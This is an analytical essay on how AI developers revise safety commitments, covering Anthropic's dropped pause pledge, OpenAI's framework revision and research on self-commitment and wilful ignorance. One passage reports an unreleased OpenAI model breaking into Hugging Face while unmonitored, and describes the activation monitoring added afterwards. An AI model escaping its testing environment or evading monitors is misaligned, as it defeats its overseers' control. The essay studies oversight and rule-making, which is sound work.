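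That year of effort is good evidence that Anthropic's staff couldn't change the policy on a whim. It reassures outsiders less, because everyone who did the work or approved the result belonged to the company or its governing bodies. Still, Karnofsky has a serious answer to people who demand especially strong evidence before a company loosens a rule. He says the old policy was distorting Anthropic's safety work every day, so keeping it did harm too. Outsiders can't easily check this, because most of the distortion he describes took place in internal meetings.

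Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They say a company that can't meet its own standard can pause, use the escape clause, or drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they still expect the change to make the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also fear that other developers will weaken their promises without adding new transparency.

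They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals or board approval before it releases any model above a certain ability. If the problem is that no company can act alone, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more of this. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and in October the company promised to publish proposals for regulating the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to.

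### Who relied on the pledge

A person relies on a rule if she makes a decision because she expects others to keep it, and is worse off if they don't. Because Anthropic has promised to pause, an engineer might turn down another job to join the company, or a critic might stop campaigning against it. Showing reliance would require evidence that the person believed the promise, acted on it and lost something as a result.

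There is good evidence that people believed the commitments were binding. Thomas, who supports version 3.0, concedes that much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound far firmer than they turned out to be. He includes himself among those who acted poorly in hindsight. His admission is more credible because it goes against his own interest and his employer's. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, says employees first reassured him that Anthropic would not push the frontier, and that the policy later became the company's main basis for claiming to be safe.

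The evidence that people acted on this belief is weaker. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI policy, alleges that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more open to binding ones. Thomas agrees that the policy played some role in recruitment, though he thinks talk of staying behind the frontier mattered more. Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks the commitments plausibly helped Anthropic raise money, but he couldn't confirm this. Thomas wouldn't discuss fundraising, except to say that the company's first big funding round came well before the policy.

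The evidence that anyone lost something by relying on the pause pledge is weaker still. Karnofsky said he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important plans as a result. Mowshowitz, who collected many of the complaints, doesn't name anyone who took a job or made an investment because of the pledge. Such people may still exist. Those with the most to say may still work at Anthropic or own its shares, and a critic who decided not to write an article would have left no record. Someone could ask employees who joined between September 2023 and February 2026 what they had expected the company to do and whether they would have joined without the pledge.

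### What Anthropic did after dropping the pledge

Anthropic offered its risk reports and its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates, as better ways to hold it to account. The risk reports have impressed at least one of Anthropic's critics. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the 186-page August 2026 edition revealed that the company had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse, as ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains.

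Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admitted he was wrong to doubt these reports, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information it didn't have to disclose. That supports Karnofsky's prediction that the company would be more candid if bad news no longer triggered a pause. But this is only one report, and Anthropic rated no risk in it above "low". Deciding whether to call a risk high will be a harder test of the company's candor.

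The roadmap is easier to follow over time, because Anthropic archives the goals that it completes or changes. The original wording and dates come from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026):

| Goal set in February 2026 | Original date | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic started two and reported that it had broadly achieved both. |
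| Study how customer data policies affect safeguards | 1 April 2026 | It finished on 29 March and decided not to set a further goal. |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | It declared the goal met on 8 July and later set two new ones. |
| Check systematically that Claude's training and behaviour fit its constitution | 1 October 2026 | It retired the goal without a replacement. |
| Beat outside testers at finding ways round its weapons safeguards | 1 January 2027 | It finished on 6 October. |

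Anthropic met the goal on testing most convincingly. It had said in advance how it would compare its own results with those of the people it pays to find weaknesses. Its automated system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, taking a day or two instead of the weeks or months people had needed.

The deadlines for the security projects can change. Ten days before one project was due in May, Anthropic moved its deadline to the end of September so that staff could work on more basic security improvements, which may well have been a better use of their time. The company met the new deadline, though it reported that it had not concentrated on the physical security measures in the original plan.

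The retired goal concerned Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Anthropic (2026) says it met much of this goal but tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It also started checking samples of training data for conflicts with the constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a good reason to stop only if the checks could have found a problem, which Anthropic could have tested by planting a few known violations in the data. The company says it will publish more about its thinking on alignment goals, and its July policy still lists systematic alignment assessments among the things it will do.

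The new policy faced a more direct test late in 2026, when Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January, though no rule required it to. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever gave up something important to pause for an extended period. It is debatable whether two months meets that condition, but the delay is evidence against the view that only a binding pledge would make Anthropic slow down at all.

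The other event concerns the policy's threshold for automated research. Under the July version, models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles compared with its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and further acceleration looks likely. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled and that AI explained most of the acceleration, which comes close to meeting the second condition. METR may not have used the policy's baseline, so its estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. But the company can't easily rule it out, and it now has to make the kind of judgement that Karnofsky found so difficult under the old thresholds. The consequences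 of crossing are milder this time, and include an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports but not a pause.

### OpenAI's revision after an incident

OpenAI calls its equivalent policy the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. This resembles Anthropic's second escape clause, except that Anthropic could act when a rival was merely about to cross a threshold. Both companies' promises therefore depended partly on the least careful frontier developer. If each company believes the other has weaker safeguards, both can weaken their own without either admitting that it did so first.

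OpenAI's revision, announced on 18 August 2026, had a different cause. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had also found that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the framework's critical threshold for hacking ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company said the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

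OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. It responded by requiring monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning to train a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Programs now inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed. OpenAI also paused some training for about two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

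An incident gives the people revising a rule much better evidence than a forecast does. OpenAI knew that a model had escaped, that nobody had been monitoring it, and why, so it could require a specific remedy and measure the cost. Anthropic had to predict how its rivals and governments would respond to a pause that hadn't happened. OpenAI's change should also need less evidence, because it tightened the company's rules by adding monitoring, while Anthropic loosened its rules.

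If a company waits for an incident before revising its safety policy, somebody else suffers the harm first, and the company may fix the last failure while neglecting the next. For example, it can learn a lot about monitoring from a breach at Hugging Face, but very little about biological weapons. Anthropic had time to circulate drafts, hear objections and write down its reasons before it had a dangerous model and had to choose. Karnofsky thought a last-minute change would have sent other companies a much worse signal, and he was probably right.

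OpenAI was also changing its framework just as the old one was about to matter. If Astra had reached the critical threshold, OpenAI would have had to follow the existing requirements. A rewrite could strengthen monitoring while weakening the requirements for a critical model, and the publicity about the breach would make the weaker part easier to miss. The fairest comparison is therefore between the old and new requirements for a model like Astra, whatever OpenAI emphasizes in its announcement.

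### Who stands to gain

Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake in the pause pledge. If it had stopped releasing models, it would have lost customers and investors to competitors, and its employees own shares whose value depends on its growth. Habryka says the senior staff who drafted the policy are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars each. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, so his household has an unusually large interest in the company. These interests don't refute his arguments, several of which his critics accept, but his report of how the old policy distorted safety work needs support from someone who would not profit from the change.

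OpenAI wanted to release Astra, but another breach could have driven away customers and brought stricter regulation. It spent a fifth more on computing for some of its most important training, which was a more convincing sign of concern than a statement would have been.

The critics have less money at stake, but they have interests too. Habryka's forum and Mowshowitz's newsletter both depend on readers who care about AI risk, and a broken promise by a famous company attracts attention. Both men had doubted Anthropic before, so the change also vindicated them. Mowshowitz is more believable when he praises the risk reports, because that meant admitting a mistake.

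Even potential reviewers may have a conflict of interest. Karnofsky points out that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to review the company's reports. A reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares might still hope for a grant from someone who does. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and it could ask candidates how much of their funding comes from the company's staff.

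## How revision becomes a loophole and what limits it

A group can loosen a rule for a bad reason while everyone in it believes the reason is good. The group will cite new evidence in its minutes, and some of that evidence will be real. But if it changes the rule whenever the rule is inconvenient, revision has become a loophole, and the group no longer avoids what it wrote the rule to prevent.

### How a cost turns into a reason

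Suppose a small safety group has a rule against training models "near the frontier" because it believes smaller models are good enough for its research. For two years the rule makes no difference, since the group can't afford a large training run, but then a donor offers to pay for one.

Until the offer, nobody had checked whether smaller models were good enough. Now two members search the literature for experiments that needed a larger model. They soon find some, as they would have in either of the previous two years. Nobody spends that week looking for reasons to keep the rule, because the group doesn't need an argument to keep it.

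The wording also helps them, because the group never defined "near the frontier". A model that would have broken the rule last year can now be described as well behind this year's best. PsyPost's *Ambiguous situations make it easier to justify ethical transgressions* (2015) describes two experiments on this mechanism. People tend to cheat only as far as they can justify it to themselves, and ambiguity gives them a justification.

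The group votes to allow the run and records in the minutes that its members have learned more about the value of large models. That is true, but the minutes omit that the evidence was available before there was money for the run. A year later someone proposes a run four times as large, and anyone who objects has to explain how it differs from the one the group approved.

Nobody in this story lied. A justified revision could start the same way, since people often notice that a rule is outdated only when following it puts them at a disadvantage. The timing is more revealing than the arguments, as it was with the researcher whose view changed in the week of a pay offer. The rule against capabilities work weakened in a similar way, one project at a time.

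### How small chances add up

Even a group that usually resists such arguments will probably give in eventually if it reviews its rule often. Suppose the rule remains sound, and each quarterly review has a 10 percent chance of loosening it without good reason. If the reviews are independent, the chance that this happens at least once in three years is

$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 0.72.$$

| Chance of an unjustified loosening per review | Quarterly reviews for three years | Yearly reviews for three years |
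|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 27% |
| 5% | 46% | 14% |
| 1% | 11% | 3% |

The calculation assumes that one loosening doesn't affect the next. If the first one sets a precedent and raises the chance of another at each later review from 10 to 20 percent, the probability of two or more loosenings in three years rises from 34 to 50 percent.

It also ignores the possibility that the group will repair its mistakes. If each review after the group wrongly loosens the rule has an even chance of restoring it, the chance that the rule is wrongly loose at the end of the three years is only about 17 percent. A group that can reverse its mistakes can therefore tolerate many more reviews than one whose rule protects a secret.

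### Excuses that nobody can check

A person can release herself from her own rule at any moment, so it isn't obvious how it could restrain her. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) explains this with a mathematical model of self-reputation. In the model, a person doesn't know how strong her will is. She finds out while being tempted, but later she can't accurately recall how the temptation felt, so she judges herself by what she did. If she gives in today, she will conclude that she is probably weak, and tomorrow she may not even try. Fear of that conclusion gives her a reason to hold out today.

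They cite an experiment by Kirby and Guastello that fits this idea. Each participant preferred a small payment now to a larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both payments were ten days further away. The experimenters then told the participants they would face the same choice four more times and could choose differently each time. This alone led 33 percent to switch to the larger payment. When the experimenters also suggested that the present choice was the best predictor of the later ones, 46 percent switched, although the sample was too small to show that the suggestion made a difference.

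Even a strong-willed person should sometimes break a rule, which causes a problem when she, or anyone watching her, can't tell a good excuse from a bad one. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a group's colleagues think the group is equally likely to have strong or weak resolve. Real emergencies arise on 10 percent of occasions. A group with strong resolve breaks its rule only in those emergencies. A group with weak resolve breaks it on 60 percent of occasions, including every emergency, and always claims that there was an emergency.

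| Why the group broke its rule | Colleagues' belief that it is strong, if they can check | The same belief, if they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| A real emergency | 50% | 14% |
| Convenience | 0% | 14% |

If colleagues can confirm the emergency, the group's reputation doesn't suffer, because either kind of group would have done the same. If they can't, they have to judge by how often each kind breaks its rule, and their confidence in the group falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or 14 percent. A group with a real emergency therefore loses trust because of other groups' bad excuses, while a group that acted for convenience loses less than it would if anyone could check.

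Bénabou and Tirole reach a similar result. If a person can reliably tell afterwards whether her excuse was good, and she starts with enough self-confidence, she can keep a rule that allows exceptions in hard cases. If she can always talk herself into an excuse, the rule stops working. Weak-willed people then give in more often in easy cases, while strong-willed people refuse exceptions they should make. Bénabou and Tirole present this difference as a testable prediction but don't test it.

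Rigid rules are also risky. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, which they use to explain misers and workaholics, a person may keep to a rule even when it does her more harm than good, just to prove to herself that she can. If she treats any lapse as proof of weakness, one small lapse can end her self-control altogether.

Keeping a record can help, but only if people have reason to keep it honestly. A person who has lapsed has a motive to write a false entry in her diary. In the model, she doesn't if inventing a convincing entry takes enough effort and other evidence of the lapse is likely enough to turn up. A safety group's log of exceptions is therefore more believable when someone outside the group holds part of the evidence, such as the group's computing bill.

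### A minimum with freedom above it

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied what a person should forbid herself when she expects both temptation and useful news. In their model, she has to divide her money between spending and saving. By the time she learns how badly she needs to spend, she will also be tempted to spend too much. Nobody else can verify her need, so she can't sign a contract that sets the right amount for each case. She can only remove some of her options in advance.

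They show that under a fairly broad condition the best restriction is a minimum amount of saving, with complete freedom above it. Someone who wants to save less than any real need could justify is responding only to temptation, so she loses nothing useful when the rule stops her. Above the minimum, her choices reflect information that nobody had when she made the rule. The minimum should be higher when the temptation is stronger.

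The same reasoning applies to a company that must wait before using a new AI model in its own research. In this simpler example, the right wait is equally likely to be any length from 30 to 130 days, depending on facts that only the company knows. The company always wants to wait 30 days less than it should. The last column averages the squared error in days, so large errors count more.

| Rule | What the company does | Average squared error |
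|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait | Waits 80 days every time | 833 |
| Full discretion | Waits 30 days too few every time | 900 |
| Minimum of 60 days | Waits 60 days, or longer when it wants to | 540 |

The minimum does better than either extreme, but discretion is worth having only if the person who holds it isn't too biased. If the company wanted to cut each wait by 50 days instead of 30, the best minimum would be 80 days, and the company would never choose to wait longer, so the minimum would become a fixed wait.

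Amador and colleagues' result requires, roughly, that cases don't become rare too quickly as the need to spend grows. Otherwise, a more complicated restriction can do better, such as one that also forbids some choices in the middle. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of Amador and colleagues' other results. They showed that it can be best to let a person take an exception only if she also gives something up solely to make the exception less attractive.

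That resembles a kind of goal that the marketing researchers Marissa Sharif and Suzanne Shu studied in 2017. Someone who wants to exercise can aim for five days a week, or for seven days with two emergency days on which she may skip. Both goals permit the same behaviour. But using an emergency day feels like a loss, because she might need it later, so the second goal gives her slack while making her slightly reluctant to use it. Sharif and Shu found that people liked goals with such a reserve and persisted longer with them. Unlike their participants, an AI company might benefit from arguing that every day is an emergency.

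### People who would rather not know

Both models concern people who have information and may misuse it, but people can also escape a rule by never learning that it applies. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Kuang, Dana and Weber, 2007) reports an experiment in which people chose between two payments. One gave the chooser $6 and a stranger $1, and the other gave each of them $5. When choosers could see all the amounts, 74 percent chose the equal split.

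Other participants could see only their own payment. A coin toss had decided whether the stranger's payments were the same as before or swapped, in which case taking $6 would also give the stranger $5. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button. Grossman and Hua (2025) report in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* that 44 percent didn't click. Among participants whose interests did conflict with the stranger's, only 37 percent chose the equal split, half the share that did when everybody could see the amounts.

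Some people may have been too lazy or impatient to click. Larson and Capra tested this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009) by asking each participant to open one of two folders. Opening either folder took the same time and effort, but only one revealed the stranger's payment. They also arranged the payments so that the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. Slightly more than half of the participants still chose not to know, and all of them took the $6. The share who chose the equal split fell from 78 to 22 percent. Those percentages are consistent with groups of only nine people each, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

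Larger samples confirm the effect but suggest it is smaller. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that 40 percent of people chose not to learn the consequences when they had the option. People were 15.6 percentage points more likely to be generous when told the consequences than when they could choose not to learn them. That is less than half the 37-point gap in the original experiment.

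The results also vary a lot. Across the 14 studies that Grossman and Hua could compare, 45 percent of participants stayed ignorant, but the share in a single study ranged from 16 to 73 percent. Some researchers found no effect, for instance in Norwegian samples and in decisions about donations. Some participants may stay ignorant because they aren't paying attention, not because they want an excuse.

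One of the stronger findings, from Grossman, is that defaults affect whether people avoid information. Far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose whether to see the information, and fewer still when they saw it unless they declined. This matters for rules that depend on a test, because a company that must add expensive safeguards once it finds a dangerous ability in a model has a reason not to look. Scheduling the test for every model and requiring a signature to cancel it would make it harder to avoid the answer by doing nothing.

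### From individuals to organizations

The participants in these experiments gave up a dollar to help a stranger, and most of them decided alone. A company considering a pause may lose billions, and dozens of people take part in the decision. The percentages therefore don't apply to companies, and it isn't clear whether they would be higher or lower.

Sharing a decision may make people more selfish. Kuang and colleagues ran another version in which two people decided together, and the stranger did badly only if both chose the selfish option. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) reports that each of them was much more likely to be selfish than someone deciding alone. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, think this has a different cause from choosing not to know. If the stranger gets only $1, both people must have been selfish, so neither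 can hide their choice. They are probably more selfish because they feel less responsible. A board with nine members might have the same problem.

Colleagues also influence what people believe. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* notes that a biased belief is much easier to keep when all of one's peers share it. Staff at an AI company work with people who own the same shares and have heard the same arguments for owning them.

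Bénabou and Tirole's mechanism depends on people forgetting their motives, and organizations may forget even faster, because turnover removes the staff who remember why they made an exception. But an organization has more people who can independently check a premise or record the reasons.

Economists already apply the model of commitment and flexibility to governments, but this extends the theory without testing it. Amador and colleagues suggest that a constitution could cap public spending if the government tends to overspend but knows more than its citizens about what the country needs. Halac and Yared studied a government whose needs persist from one year to the next. That is probably closer to AI, where a company that faces strong competition this quarter will probably face it next quarter too and can use the same excuse again.

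### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Biologists have faced the problem of a rule that restricts nobody until someone becomes able to break it. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a ban on growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament made this law in 1990. Other countries and scientific bodies adopted the same limit. At around that age the primitive streak appears, a band of cells that marks where the body will form. After that an embryo can no longer split into twins, so some people regard this as the point when an individual begins to develop. The committee also set the limit in days because it wanted one that anyone could easily check.

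In 1984 scientists couldn't keep embryos alive in a dish for much more than a week. In May 2016 two teams reported that they had grown them for 12 to 13 days and had ended the experiments because of the 14-day limit. Scientists and ethicists soon began to argue about extending it. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, kept the limit in the version it published that month. In the 2021 version, it removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research and didn't set a new limit. It called for public discussion and said that specialized committees could consider individual projects where the public supported them and the law allowed it.

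Those who defend this as learning can say that the original limit was a compromise between respect for the embryo and the benefits of research. The Warnock committee couldn't give much weight to experiments that nobody knew how to do. By 2021 scientists had good reason to think that studying the third and fourth weeks would help explain miscarriages and birth defects. The expected benefits had grown, so it made sense to reconsider the compromise. The society also took five years over the change, and it couldn't override national laws.

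Critics can reply that the moral reason for the limit hadn't changed, since the primitive streak still appears at about the same age. But scientists could now reach the limit, which also gave them a motive to move it. If people drop a limit as soon as they can cross it, it never prevented anything. The society also represents the researchers who would benefit.

Both sides have a point, but removing the old limit without setting a new one is harder to defend than reconsidering it. Evidence that research in the third and fourth weeks is valuable supports the 28-day limit that some ethicists had proposed, but not the absence of any fixed limit. A defender could answer that a committee can set a shorter limit for each project, but outsiders will find it much harder to check a committee's judgement than to check compliance with a 14-day limit.

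Rules about AI systems that nobody can build yet will go through the same thing. They are easy to adopt because following them requires no sacrifice yet, and the people who write them learn what they must give up only when the systems arrive. If the writers state at the start whether becoming able to break a rule would by itself be a reason to change it, later reviewers will have less to argue about.

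### Tests for a justified revision

The way excuses develop suggests that when someone proposes loosening a rule, the group should ask whether a premise has failed that it named before anyone wanted the change. When the group with the donor adopted its rule, it could have written down that it would reconsider if two of its planned experiments failed on the largest model it was allowed to train. It could then have ignored the papers its members found after the offer, or at least given them less weight.

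This test can be too lenient or too strict. A group that lists many premises will nearly always have one that has failed. With ten independent premises, each with a 10 percent chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is 65 percent. The group therefore has to say which premises are essential. A group may also discover a good reason that nobody foresaw, as the embryo researchers could claim to have done. Rejecting every unforeseen reason would be foolish, so the group could record the new reason, say what evidence would count against it, and decide at the next scheduled review.

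One test of a revision is whether the people who adopted the rule would have accepted the change if someone had described the situation to them in advance. If the six-person group had been asked at the start whether a donor's offer and a few papers in favour of larger models should be enough to drop the rule, it would probably have said no. Like the researcher with a personal resolution, the group shouldn't rely on memory. When it adopts the rule, it can write down a few imaginary cases and what it thinks it should do in each. The founders may still have been wrong, though, and a group that always defers to them can't learn anything that would have surprised them.

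Reviewers should also check whether the changes all favour the people who make them. If an unbiased group's revisions were equally likely to help or hinder it, six in a row would all help it only 1.6 percent of the time. But the evidence may have moved in one direction. If each change had an 80 percent chance of favouring the group for good reasons, six in a row would do so 26 percent of the time, so such a run would give little reason for suspicion. A group can also improve its record by adding a few small restrictions that would never have affected it. Reviewers should therefore weigh each change by how much it burdens the group, and include proposals that nobody made, such as a tightening that the evidence supported but that would have been burdensome.

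A revision that fails these tests may still be right. The six-person group might need a larger model, whatever made it look into the question. But failing them is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence or a reviewer who has nothing to gain.

### Delays, minimums and replacement safeguards

A group can also limit the damage from revisions it wrongly believes are justified if it waits before a looser rule takes effect. Kirby and Guastello's participants were more patient when neither payment was immediate, and a 90-day delay puts the person proposing a change in the same position. If the delay led a group to drop half of its unjustified changes, the chance of such a change at each quarterly review would fall from 10 to 5 percent, and the chance of at least one in three years would fall from 72 to 46 percent.

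A delay does little to counter an interest that outlasts it. If releasing a model would raise the value of an employee's shares, it will still do so after a 90-day delay, so she will probably still favour the release. People who know about the delay can also propose changes before they need them and keep a supply of approved exceptions ready. A group could prevent this by letting an approved change expire if nobody uses it within a few months. The delay shouldn't apply to changes that tighten a rule, since a newly discovered danger may cause harm before the delay ends.

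A fixed minimum restricts what any review can change. For example, a company could leave most of its testing schedule open to revision but require at least one full set of tests before every release. If Amador and colleagues are right, this is better than fixing the whole schedule, provided managers know something useful and aren't too biased. But a company is likely to choose a minimum so low that it never matters, and staff may treat it as the target. The company can also revise the minimum like any other rule, unless only someone outside the company can change it. The stem cell society's guidelines couldn't alter British law, so British researchers still had a limit after the society dropped its own.

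A group can also require anyone who loosens a rule to replace it with another safeguard against the same danger. The group can then drop a method that doesn't work and still keep the protection. But the person who proposes the new safeguard usually also judges whether it is as good as the old one. If each replacement gives 90 percent of the protection of the one before, nobody may notice any single loss, but after five changes only 59 percent of the original protection is left. Reviewers should therefore compare every new safeguard with the original rule, not just the latest version. They should also keep the old safeguard running until the new one has worked for a while, since a company may announce a replacement long before building it.

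For cases that can't wait, the group could allow itself a few exceptions, perhaps two a year, and publish its reasons each time it uses one. People would then have to consider whether they might need the exception more later. But they might start to treat the exceptions as an allowance and use up any that are left at the end of each year. Limiting the number of exceptions also doesn't limit their size, and a single one may be enough to train the model that the rule was meant to prevent.

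Under these limits, the six-person group could still have accepted the donor's money. It would have had to wait 90 days, set a cap on the size of the training run that its members couldn't increase on their own, and find some other way to avoid adding to the race, such as keeping the trained model private. The donor might have lost patience and given the money to someone else. The group has to be willing to lose such offers now and then, including some it could safely have accepted.
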